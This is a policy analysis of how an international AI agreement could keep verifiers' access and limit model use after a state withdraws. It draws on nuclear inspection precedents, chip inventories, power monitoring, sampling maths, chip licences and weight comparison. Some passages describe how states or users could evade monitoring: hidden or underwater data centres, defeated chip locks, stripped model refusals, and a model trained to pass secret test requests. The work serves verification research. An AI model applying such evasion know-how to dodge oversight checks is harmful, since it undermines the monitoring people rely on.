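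### Proposals to keep nuclear inspectors in place

Experts on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have spent more time on inspectors' access after a state withdraws. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, and a state can leave with three months' notice. A state could therefore build an enrichment plant with foreign help as a member, then withdraw and use the plant to make weapons material without inspectors present.

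Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, proposed two ways to close this gap. One was for the UN Security Council to adopt a binding resolution in advance, requiring any state that broke its safeguards obligations and then withdrew to keep its nuclear material and facilities under inspection. The Council would then not have to negotiate the rule during a crisis, when allies would be most likely to protect the departing state.

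His other proposal was a separate safeguards agreement for the most sensitive facilities, which would remain in force if the state left the NPT. The IAEA already had a model in an older type of agreement that covers particular facilities and materials and does not depend on NPT membership. Access at Votkinsk similarly continued because it had a second legal basis. An AI agreement could do the same by putting verifier access in a separate protocol with its own term, so that leaving the main agreement would not by itself withdraw a state from the protocol.

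The Security Council adopted only part of this approach. Resolution 1887, passed unanimously in September 2009, affirms that a state remains responsible for violations of the NPT committed before it withdrew, and commits the Council to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It urges nuclear exporters to make buyers agree that, if they end their safeguards agreements, safeguards will continue on the supplied goods and on any special nuclear material made with them. It also encourages exporters to reserve a right to demand the goods back. These are recommendations to exporters, so they do not require a departing state to admit inspectors unless it has accepted such a condition in a supply contract or agreement.

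Some governments have opposed going further, arguing that the NPT gives members a right to withdraw and that new conditions would rewrite it. NPT review conferences have discussed the consequences of withdrawal without agreeing on binding rules. A new AI agreement could avoid that objection by including conditions on withdrawal from the start.

The Security Council could not be relied on to enforce an AI agreement, because the United States and China are permanent members and either could veto action against itself after withdrawing. Conditions on chip sales are more promising for countries that import their AI chips. A seller could require that verifiers keep access to the chips for a stated period even if the buyer left the agreement. Such conditions would do little to bind the United States, or China if it made enough of its own chips.

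### What North Korea's expulsions showed

North Korea has twice made international nuclear inspectors leave, once while it was a member of the NPT and once after declaring that it had left the treaty. It first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that the agency suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. The government suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the country's plutonium programme, and inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear complex to verify the freeze.

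That arrangement collapsed in December 2002, when North Korean officials broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. The last of them left by the end of the month. On 10 January 2003, the government announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. Other members disputed the procedure and never formally settled the country's status.

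North Korea was still a member when it expelled those inspectors, and its safeguards agreement was in force, so a survival clause would have added nothing to its legal duties that month. Every other government could tell from the expulsion that something was wrong, but North Korea still tested a nuclear device less than four years later. An inspection duty can be expected to provide at least that warning against a determined state, and the warning is useful only if other states are ready to act on it.

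Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 to monitor the shutdown of its main facilities, although North Korea still regarded itself as outside the NPT. They came under a special arrangement, part of a deal in which other governments promised fuel and political concessions. This may be the closest precedent for the access a tail would require, since a state that claimed to have withdrawn let international inspectors into its most sensitive sites. The access lasted about 21 months, until North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch. North Korea tested another nuclear device in May.

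The episode suggests that a state outside a treaty may accept inspectors while it gets something in return, and that it can end the arrangement within days. North Korea is an extreme case, because it was already isolated and wanted a nuclear deterrent. A withdrawing state with more trade and alliances to protect might behave better, but it could expel inspectors just as easily. The remaining members should therefore collect as much evidence as possible during the notice period and agree beforehand how to respond to an expulsion.

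### Terms an AI agreement would have to keep alive

A withdrawing state could also obstruct verifiers without openly expelling them. The INF and START protocols contain dozens of practical rules that a host government must carry out, and most would lapse with the treaty. The additions suggested here to the obligations that would survive withdrawal are proposals.

Under the INF protocol, each side submitted lists of up to 200 names, and the other had 20 days to respond. The host could reject a proposed resident monitor simply by deeming the person unacceptable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities Relating to the Treaty* shows that under START, a host could refuse a visiting inspector only if the person was under indictment there, or if the host had previously convicted or expelled them. But the inspecting side had to recall anyone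 who the host decided had broken the inspection rules, and a hostile government could use that power to remove a whole team one by one.

Visas cause a similar problem. Both protocols required them to be valid for at least 24 months, and a visa of that minimum length would not cover a three-year tail. DTRA's monitors at Votkinsk usually served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks, so a government that stopped issuing visas to replacements could empty a resident team in about four months. An AI agreement could require the withdrawing state to issue visas for the full tail to current staff and a reserve list before its withdrawal took effect. If that state later removed someone, it would have to admit a replacement from the reserve list within a few days.

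INF inspectors had most of the legal protections of diplomats. Their immunity for acts they performed as inspectors continued after they left the host country, so the host could not prosecute them later. An AI agreement should state that verifiers keep this protection after their post-withdrawal access ends, even if the state expels them early. If the verifiers work for an international body, the agreement should also preserve that body's legal status in the withdrawing state's territory.

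The INF arrangements also relied heavily on embassies. Inspectors had the right to telephone their embassy, and Harahan describes a special unit at the US embassy in Moscow that met each arriving team. A state withdrawing from an AI agreement might close the inspectors' embassies in the same dispute that led it to withdraw. The AI agreement could name a third country to receive the teams and handle their emergencies.

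INF inspectors travelled at their escorts' discretion. Resident monitors could travel within 50 kilometres of the plant only for leisure and with permission. The host state also approved flight plans and drove verifiers to the site. START required a new diplomatic clearance number for inspection aircraft each calendar year. A state withdrawing from an AI agreement could delay similar steps and blame paperwork. The agreement could treat requests as approved if the state did not reply by a deadline, but verifiers would still need its drivers and guards to cooperate.

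The INF protocol did not settle who owned monitoring equipment once it was fixed in place on foreign soil. It let monitors install scales, sensors, imaging equipment and backup power at the plant gate, and barred the host from interfering with them. When inspectors brought portable equipment into the country, escorts examined it to make sure it had no other use, and both sides had to be present to open the store where it was kept. In an AI agreement, monitoring devices might sit inside a privately owned data centre. After withdrawal, the data centre's owner could claim them as part of the building or open them to find out how to defeat them. The agreement should make the devices the verifying body's property, forbid anyone else to open or move them, and let verifiers collect them when their access ends.

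Under the INF Treaty, the host provided food, lodging and transport for short visits, while the inspecting side paid for its resident team and for preparing the monitoring site. Early American estimates were that the whole operation, including escorts for Soviet inspectors, would need up to 400 staff and cost more than $120 million a year. A state that withdraws from an AI agreement will probably stop paying into its budget and may claim that it can't afford to host visits. The remaining members could pay for everything while inspectors still have access after the withdrawal. They could also ask every state for a deposit when it joins, and refund whatever is left once its surviving duties have ended.

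The INF protocol limited what inspectors could see and record. They could enter only spaces large enough to hold a banned item, and at ordinary bases their escorts took the photographs, with one copy for each side. Inspectors had to keep what they learned secret even after their assignments ended, but their own government could permit them to disclose it, and the host had no veto. That may have been tolerable between two countries that were inspecting each other, but it would worry a state that had withdrawn from an agreement. An AI agreement could allow verifiers to report whether that state was complying, but require its consent before anyone disclosed the underlying details.

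## Continuing to inspect declared data centres

Once verifiers can enter the country, they need a reliable record to compare its data centres with. The leaver would have to help make that record during the notice period, when it must still give complete answers. The MIRI draft has no procedure for this because a leaver is expected to give up its chips. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, which draws on research on verifying AI agreements. Nearly all of that research assumes that the inspected state is still a member and bound by limits on training.

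### The closing inventory and the baseline inspection

Within 30 days of giving notice, the withdrawing state would submit a closing inventory. It would list every declared data centre, with its floor plan, network wiring and maximum power supply, and every AI chip, with its model, serial number, owner and location. It would also include chips in storage or on order and data centres under construction. Otherwise a state could keep its largest site off the list by timing its exit shortly before the site opened. The Energy Charter Treaty's survival clause similarly protects investments made during the year between notice and withdrawal.

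Members should already have most of this information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. A 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is among those that include both.

A withdrawing government may still hesitate to hand over a complete list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of who owns which chips as much less sensitive than a record of how the owners use them, which would contain model weights and code. The list could also guide an attack, but the paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

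During the rest of the notice period, verifiers would make a baseline inspection of every site on the inventory. They would compare each building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would also count the chips, record the site's normal power use, and install seals, cameras and meters. Several teams could count all the chips at a site with 100,000 of them in a few weeks. If each server holds eight chips, the site would have 12,500 servers, and one team spending two minutes on each would finish in about 52 eight-hour days.

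Verifiers have to establish the baseline before exit, while they still have their full powers. If they can't find 2,000 chips listed on the inventory, they can demand an explanation, search other sites and interview staff. A month after exit, they could only record that the chips were missing.

### What each periodic check can establish

After a state withdraws, verifiers would return at intervals and look for changes from the baseline. The simplest check is to count the chips and confirm that they are the right ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests using unique identifiers for this. A printed serial number is easy to copy, but some chips can prove their identity electronically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory. A verifier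 could send the chip a random number and check that the reply was signed with the right key. A count shows that the chips were there that day, but not what they were computing or whether the state has others elsewhere.

To follow chips between visits, verifiers could compare the site's delivery records with camera footage and with seals on the server racks. They could also check a chip's rough location remotely. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server's signed challenge within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen of these servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Verifiers could use this method to show that a chip has probably not gone abroad, but not to determine which building in a city holds it.

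A data centre's network layout shows what work it is suited to. Training a large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, so operators connect thousands of them through layers of fast switches. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 chips need 256 switches in one layer and 36 in the next. If a site that served customers from many small clusters added hundreds of switches, its owner might be preparing a large training run. An inspector could see the new equipment without reading any data. This sign is becoming less reliable, however, as Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

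Scher and Thiergart describe power accounting, in which verifiers check a site's chip count by comparing its power draw with what its declared chips should need. A large excess suggests undeclared chips. General estimates of power use per chip are too rough for this. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts (MW) with servers and networking included, while Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 implies only 100 MW. A verifier who expected 150 MW when the true need was 100 could miss up to 50,000 undeclared chips. Measurements from the baseline inspection would reduce this error. A low reading is weak evidence, because chips use less power when idle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows.

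More detailed power measurements can also indicate the type of work. During training, all the chips compute and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, lacks this regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply that took at least two readings a second. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide.

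The method also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods without a main training run. A day contains 288 such periods, so a verifier who treated each one separately would get about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues show that judging a whole day at once lowers the rate to 0.1 per cent per run and would still catch most disguised runs. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

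Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, worked with real hardware but on a much smaller scale. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. Using the method in a data centre would mean putting probes inside the servers and probably keeping verifiers on site.

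None of these readings would show which model the leaver was training or how large the run would be. For that, Baker and colleagues propose that the operator declare its weights, data and code, and that verifiers rerun random segments of the work on computers both sides trust. They also propose network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for a tap on the traffic entering and leaving a cluster.

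### How many chips verifiers need to check

After the baseline inspection, verifiers could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a withdrawing state declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are missing. Checking 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

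This calculation treats each choice as independent, although verifiers would not check the same chip twice. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which is about data audits, gives the exact formula. If *k* of *n* items are bad and an auditor checks *m* of them, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For 300 checks on a register of 100,000 chips, the chance is still about 95 per cent. It depends mainly on the share of chips that is missing, so 300 checks would work almost as well on a register of a million chips with the same share missing.

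Sampling is much weaker against small gaps:

| Chips missing from 100,000 | 100 checked | 300 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Small gaps in the chip count matter less after a state withdraws than while it is a member. A group of 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of theoretical speed would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, so a member that hid 1,000 chips could break the agreement in a month. A state that has withdrawn and declared 100,000 chips may lawfully complete the same run on them in about seven hours, so it gains little by hiding a few hundred more. After withdrawal, verifiers could accept a sample that reliably catches only gaps of 1 per cent or more.

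Verifiers should draw the 300 serial numbers from the whole register and visit every site that holds one of those chips. If a state that had withdrawn had ten sites and had removed some of the chips from one, verifiers who visited a single site at random would have only a one in ten chance of choosing that site. The state should also have to stop moving chips between sites from the moment the verifiers announce the numbers until they finish their checks.

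Some gaps will be innocent, because owners routinely replace faulty chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates, from a large computing fleet, that defects missed in factory testing lead to the replacement of about 0.5 per cent of chips over their lifetime. If the leaver had replaced that share of 100,000 chips, or 500, without updating the register, a sample of 300 would have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one mismatch, even if no chips had been diverted.

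The former member should log each chip it replaces and keep the supplier's paperwork. When a chip is missing, verifiers could first ask for those documents and then check a larger sample at the same site. Baker and colleagues list stronger responses to ambiguous findings, including more intrusive checks and temporarily halting a cluster. The former member is unlikely to accept a halt, since it is no longer obliged to limit what its chips do.

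### Three levels of intrusion

To count chips, verifiers would visit the declared data centres perhaps twice a year and check a random sample. The other members would learn whether the withdrawing state still had the chips it declared, but chips moved between visits could go unnoticed for months.

Verifiers would count the chips at declared data centres and maintain seals and cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. The withdrawing state could still move its chips wherever it liked, but it would have to report any large movement within, say, seven days. If it moved 30,000 chips to a new building, it would have to report the move and the new location, but would not have to let anyone into the new site. The other members would then know that a large share of its chips was somewhere they could not inspect.

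To check workloads in full, verifiers would install taps and sensors, and the withdrawing state would declare what it ran so that verifiers could rerun parts of it.

Full workload checks make sense during membership because they show whether a member has kept to the cap on training. After withdrawal the cap no longer binds, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be lawful. Full checks would also require the departing state to expose its newest weights and code to states it may now regard as rivals. A government that left in order to train larger models would almost certainly refuse, and might expel the verifiers altogether. The duties on covered models could still justify narrower workload checks, but not monitoring everything a site does.

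Counting and locating chips requires much less of the leaver and still serves its purpose after exit. Before a leaver can start a much larger training run, it usually has to gather chips in one place, connect them and supply them with power. The other members could see these preparations weeks or months before the run finished, which would give them time to negotiate, strengthen their defences or reconsider their own limits. A leaver might tolerate the checks because they reveal its computing capacity but little about its technology. It might even want its rivals to know how many chips it has if they would otherwise overestimate the number.

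Inspecting more than chip locations is probably not worth the risk of losing access to the site. The strongest argument for it is that the other members most want to know when a large training run begins, and they can't learn this from chip locations. But if a state left to train bigger models and has assembled the chips, they could reasonably assume it is training them, even without the confirmation that further inspection would add.

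The agreement could set this boundary in the specification of the power meters. Kimpson and colleagues need at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to detect the rhythm of training. A meter that recorded only hourly averages would still support power accounting but would hide that rhythm. If the withdrawing state later wanted to reassure the others that it was not training, it could offer the faster readings in exchange, for example, for the same readings from their sites.

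### Measures that depend less on the leaver's goodwill

A state that has withdrawn can turn inspectors away, so the agreement should also use measures that continue to work between visits. Tamper-evident seals and cameras do not stop anyone from opening a rack, but they make it hard to do so secretly. Ansari argues that this standard, which the IAEA applies to its own equipment, is more realistic than trying to build devices that no state could defeat. Inspectors must eventually return to examine the seals, but a sensor that sends its readings abroad can give an earlier warning if its signal suddenly stops. A power cut could also stop the signal, so the agreement should give the state a few days to restore it before treating the loss as a breach.

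Satellites can monitor declared data centres without the withdrawing state's permission. Verifiers already know where the sites are, so analysts would only have to watch for changes such as new cooling equipment, another building or a larger electrical substation. They could not tell from the images whether the chips were still inside. Electricity records would help, but the withdrawing state usually controls the utility that holds them.

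Ansari rated 20 hardware measures in April 2026 on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The ratings for the measures most useful after exit are:

| Measure | Readiness in April 2026 | What it needs from the leaver |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Entry and escorts |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough totals; near-term for recognising AI work | Installation and no interference |
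| Chip registry | Near-term | Honest reports of moves and replacements |
| Location by signal delay | Near-term in software | Chips that are connected and answer challenges |
| Chip licences and off-switches | Needs research and development | Little, if the lock resists tampering |

Ansari also noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported a rate, but only for simulated data centres. The measures that are ready in 2026 therefore still rely mostly on the withdrawing state letting inspectors in.

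### Licences and the foreign off switch

A chip licence would depend least on the withdrawing state's cooperation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that the chip has to stop by default because its owner could block any stop signal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body issue the licences, which would let the issuer halt AI development even after the chips were in use.

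Several governments could share control of licence renewal. If five governments held signing keys and a licence needed three signatures, no single government could stop the withdrawing state's chips, but any three could do so by refusing to sign. If a licence needed all five signatures, each government would have a veto.

None of this is ready. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading thousands of small locks across each chip, notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and even longer to replace what is already in use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If chipmakers began in January 2027, licences would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035, though older chips would still have no lock.

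The locks would also have to withstand a government that owned the chips and had years to attack them. Baker and colleagues call the record of security features built into chips mixed at best, noting that lone researchers on small budgets have defeated some from leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

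States could object that even a perfect lock gives foreign governments an off switch for their computers. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely and rates the idea as politically speculative, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage. Banks, hospitals and armed forces may all come to rely on the same chips. Sharing the keys among several governments would do little to answer the objection for a state that withdraws, because the members it had just fallen out with would hold the keys. They could keep it to the old training cap by refusing to renew its licences, much as the MIRI draft would have members do by taking its chips.

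Baker and colleagues suggest a version that avoids this problem. A small set of the leaver's own chips would approve its licence requests, and verifiers would monitor all communication with them. The verifiers could see which chips requested licences but could not refuse any. During a tail, this would give them a continuous count of the chips in use. The leaver would still worry about sabotage of the approving chips, so it would need backups in secure places. An agreement signed before such chips exist could promise to adopt this version later, but should not rely on it.

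### Sites built after exit

Inspections of declared data centres cannot reveal sites that the leaver never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip, its members need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement begins. Withdrawal ends that tracking, because the leaver may then buy or make new chips and install them anywhere. Suppose it left with 100,000 declared chips and added 50,000 a year at new sites. After three years, verifiers would be able to count only 40 per cent of its chips, and a smaller share of its computing power if the newer chips were faster. The remaining members would learn most from inspections in the first year, when the leaver could still start a large run soonest with the chips it already had.

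The other members would depend heavily on satellites to find new sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. In the test they cite, image-recognition software found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

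A site just small enough to escape notice would still be useful to a state that had withdrawn. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about nine and a half months at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. More efficient chips would finish sooner on the same power.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100s underwater, and found that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Many common faults in such clusters need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. An underwater site would be easiest to spot during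 construction and maintenance, when it would need shipyards and cable-laying vessels. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised industrial sites on land more likely.

Sales records could set a rough limit on how many chips a state might be hiding after it withdraws. In one count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million. If the state imports its chips, the remaining members could subtract the number they had counted from the number they knew it had bought. If it makes its own, they would have to estimate its production from outside.

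The agreement could also require a departing state to announce any new data centre above 10 MW, without opening it to inspection. Other governments could probably use satellites to detect any it failed to announce. But this duty would cover data centres that didn't exist when the state left, and the state might fairly object to reporting them to governments that didn't report theirs. Negotiators might do better to put these announcements in a separate arrangement that bound both sides equally and that the departing state could stay in.

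## Limiting the use of models trained during membership

Verifiers who count the chips of a state that has withdrawn learn little about how it uses the models it already has. Restricting those models is harder to justify than inspecting data centres, because a model that a member trained within the agreement's limits was lawful. Scher and colleagues set the cap in the MIRI draft at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below that cap to be safe, given the algorithms of 2025. If members accepted a state's training of a model in 2029, that state can reasonably ask why they object to the same model after it leaves in 2031.

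### Which models a limit should cover

The case for limiting a model's use after withdrawal is strongest when the model was allowed to exceed the usual training cap. Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, the technical body may authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, as long as it oversees them. Members might accept a medical model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP because supervisors can check that its owner uses it for medicine. When the owner leaves the agreement, the supervision ends but the model keeps any other abilities it has. This argument probably covers only a few models, and the technical body would already have records on each.

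A state may also have trained a model with help it received as a member, such as time on jointly owned chips or confidential safety research. Scher and colleagues suggest access to AI infrastructure as one inducement to join. The other members could object if a state left and used the model to compete with them. This objection is a good reason to restrict a model trained on joint chips, but it works badly for shared research, because one useful technique could end up in every model the state trains afterwards.

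A final reason to limit a model's use is that the members may have allowed it only because they could monitor it. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can pause a training run if the model shows worrying abilities, and can require tests of the finished model. A state that withdrew could immediately resume a paused run. Taken literally, though, this reason covers every model trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, since inspectors have to approve them all. It doesn't cover models trained with less than 10²² FLOP, which need no approval.

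A proposed definition would cover any model that the state trained wholly or partly during membership, using more than 10²² FLOP in that time, if at least one of these conditions also held: the technical body had exempted the model from the cap, had paused its training, or had approved it with written conditions on its use, or the state had trained it on shared chips. The parties would list these models by name before the withdrawal took effect. The withdrawing state could do as it liked with its other models, which would matter less anyway as algorithms improved.

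Derived models are harder to define when they are trained on a covered model's outputs than when they are made by further training or merging. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, note that the lineages of modern models are already heavily entangled. A model trained on the public internet will probably take in some text that a covered model wrote. The clause could therefore count a model trained on outputs as derived only if the withdrawing state generated those outputs for training.

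### A run that is 70 per cent complete at exit

Suppose a member has permission to train a medical model using 10²⁵ FLOP. Training would take about 58 days on the member's 5,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. The member's withdrawal takes effect when the run is 70 per cent complete, with about 17 days left.

If the clause's coverage depends on the date training began, it covers the medical model. It would also cover a run that the state started an hour before it left, but not one that began before the state joined and finished while it was a member. If coverage depends on the date training ended, the clause does not cover the medical model, although the state did 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the training under supervision.

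The clause could instead cover a model if at least half of its training computation took place during membership. If the run ends as planned, the share is 70 per cent and the clause covers the model. But the withdrawing state could reduce the share to less than half by training for longer and using more than 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after exit. That would take about 41 days on the same chips, or two days on 100,000 of them.

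A simpler rule would cover all weights that existed when the state withdrew. The unfinished medical model would then be covered, and the last 30 per cent of the run would count as further training, which the agreement could permit or forbid. The copy that existed at withdrawal would remain covered however much training the state did afterwards. Any of these rules would require records proving when the computation took place, and would give some states a reason to hurry or delay a run.

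### Six possible limits

| Limit | What a breach looks like | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | The leaver trains the saved weights on new data | Its own staff; verifiers only if they can check workloads or test the resulting model |
| No transfer or public release | The leaver sends the file to an ally or posts it online | Everyone, if it is online; otherwise the sender, the recipient and perhaps intelligence services |
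| No military use | The armed forces run a copy on a classified network | Insiders and perhaps intelligence services |
| Continued safeguards | The leaver removes the model's refusals or filters | Any user of a public service; no outsider if the copy is internal |
| Custody by a third party | The leaver keeps a copy outside the custodian's store | The custodian sees only how the leaver uses the official copy |
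| Deletion | The leaver hides a copy before erasing the rest | Witnesses see only the copies the leaver shows them |

A ban on all further training would stop the withdrawing state from repairing security flaws or improving a model's safeguards. A compute threshold, like the MIRI draft's 10²³ FLOP for older models, would leave room for this work. But 100,000 H100s could reach that threshold in about 42 minutes. Verifiers who visited twice a year to count chips would have almost no chance of noticing, so they would have to rely on testing the models that the state later released or offered to users.

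A ban on transferring or releasing models is easier for a state that has withdrawn to accept, because a government that left to get ahead of its rivals already has reasons to guard its best models. The ban also prevents irreversible harm, which makes it the most useful of the six.

Other members would care a great deal about military use, but a ban on it is the least realistic limit. A state that left because its supreme interests were at risk would be very unlikely to deny its armed forces software that its rivals could still use. Military use is also hard to define, since the same general model might write payroll software for a defence ministry and help plan air strikes. A promise not to use covered models for military purposes might have some diplomatic value, but other governments could not rely on the departing state to keep it.

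Continued safeguards are more promising, because verifiers could test a public service from abroad by sending it requests it should refuse. One harmful answer would not prove a breach, because even an unchanged model will sometimes fail. Scher and colleagues point out that users can fairly easily get round the safeguards on current models. Verifiers could instead run a fixed set of requests during the notice period and repeat it after exit. If the model gave harmful answers to 3 per cent of them before and 40 per cent afterwards, the departing state would need to explain the increase. The requests would have to stay secret, or the state could train the model to refuse those and little else.

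Custody could mean that a neutral body holds the only copy of the weights and runs the model for the withdrawing state. The custodian could then cut off the service, so this arrangement would raise the same objection as a foreign-controlled off switch for chips. The custodian also could not prove that its copy was the only one.

Custody would be better used to keep a sealed reference copy for comparison with models that the leaver releases later. An agreement could build on the MIRI draft, which lets its technical body request copies of monitored models. Article XIII bars other members from accessing a model without its owner's permission, but the body must share everything it receives with the United States and China, so an agreement should exempt weights from that sharing rule. The custodian could open the reference copy only for a named test, with the leaver's representatives present.

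Requiring a state to delete its models is the harshest limit. Verifiers could confirm deletion only for the copies they knew about, and a state could hide others because even a very large model fits on a few storage drives. The requirement makes most sense for an exempted model, because the state accepted supervision in order to train it. Any such exemption would have to come with a warning that the state must delete the model if it withdraws.

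### Deletion orders in the United States

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models before, at least within one country. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, calls the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces its first use to a 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithms that came wholly or partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. In January 2021, the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had developed facial recognition technology with its users' photographs. Everalbum had 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product", meaning models or algorithms that it had developed "in whole or in part" with the improperly obtained data.

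Before its Everalbum decision, the FTC had let violators keep technology that drew much of its value from the data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a commissioner who, for that reason, called the decision "an important course correction".

A treaty could adopt the 90-day deadline, which is well within a twelve-month notice period. The phrase "in whole or in part" would be riskier to adopt. It is appropriate for a company that should never have had the data, but in a survival clause it would cover every derived model.

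The FTC's legal basis for ordering a company to delete its models does not carry over to a treaty. According to Mintz, FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter traced this power to the agency's authority to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law". A withdrawing state that trained its models lawfully has committed no violation, so its duty to delete them would have to rest on the consent it gave when it joined. Everalbum also agreed to its order, and Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse* notes that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations. But the company was subject to American courts, whereas few courts could compel a state that had withdrawn.

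The two settlements also do not show what the FTC would do today. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a significant shift in federal AI policy since January 2025, when the new administration issued an executive order requiring agencies to reconsider actions that conflicted with its aims.

### Weights that are already public

If a developer has published a model's weights, an order for the withdrawing state to delete its own files would not remove the copies held elsewhere. Anyone who downloads the weights has a complete copy, which they can run without contacting the developer and share with others.

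The list of covered models should leave out any whose weights were already public. Stopping only the withdrawing state from using such a model would do little to reduce the danger, since everyone else could still use it. Limiting large-scale further training of these models would still have some effect, because most people who download a model don't have the chips for it.

If a covered model appeared online after a state withdrew, the other members would probably know within days, but they might not know whether the government had released it, an employee had leaked it or a foreign spy had stolen it. The agreement could therefore require the withdrawing state to protect the weights with specified security measures. The other members could then ask whether it had taken those measures, without having to identify who was responsible.

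### Comparing two sets of weights

A state accused of releasing or retraining a covered model after withdrawing might reply that it had trained a new one. Verifiers can usually test that claim if they have both models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on training starting from random numbers. A model contains layers of small computing units, and a developer could rearrange the units within a layer without changing the model's answers. If two models had separate random starts, the order of similar units in one should be unrelated to their order in the other, whereas a model and its descendant normally keep the same order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the two orders agree.

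The result is a p-value, the probability of agreement at least that close if the models were unrelated. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. This was true even for a model whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third as much data as the original training used. The method also confirmed that a leaked model from the French company Mistral descended from Meta's Llama 2.

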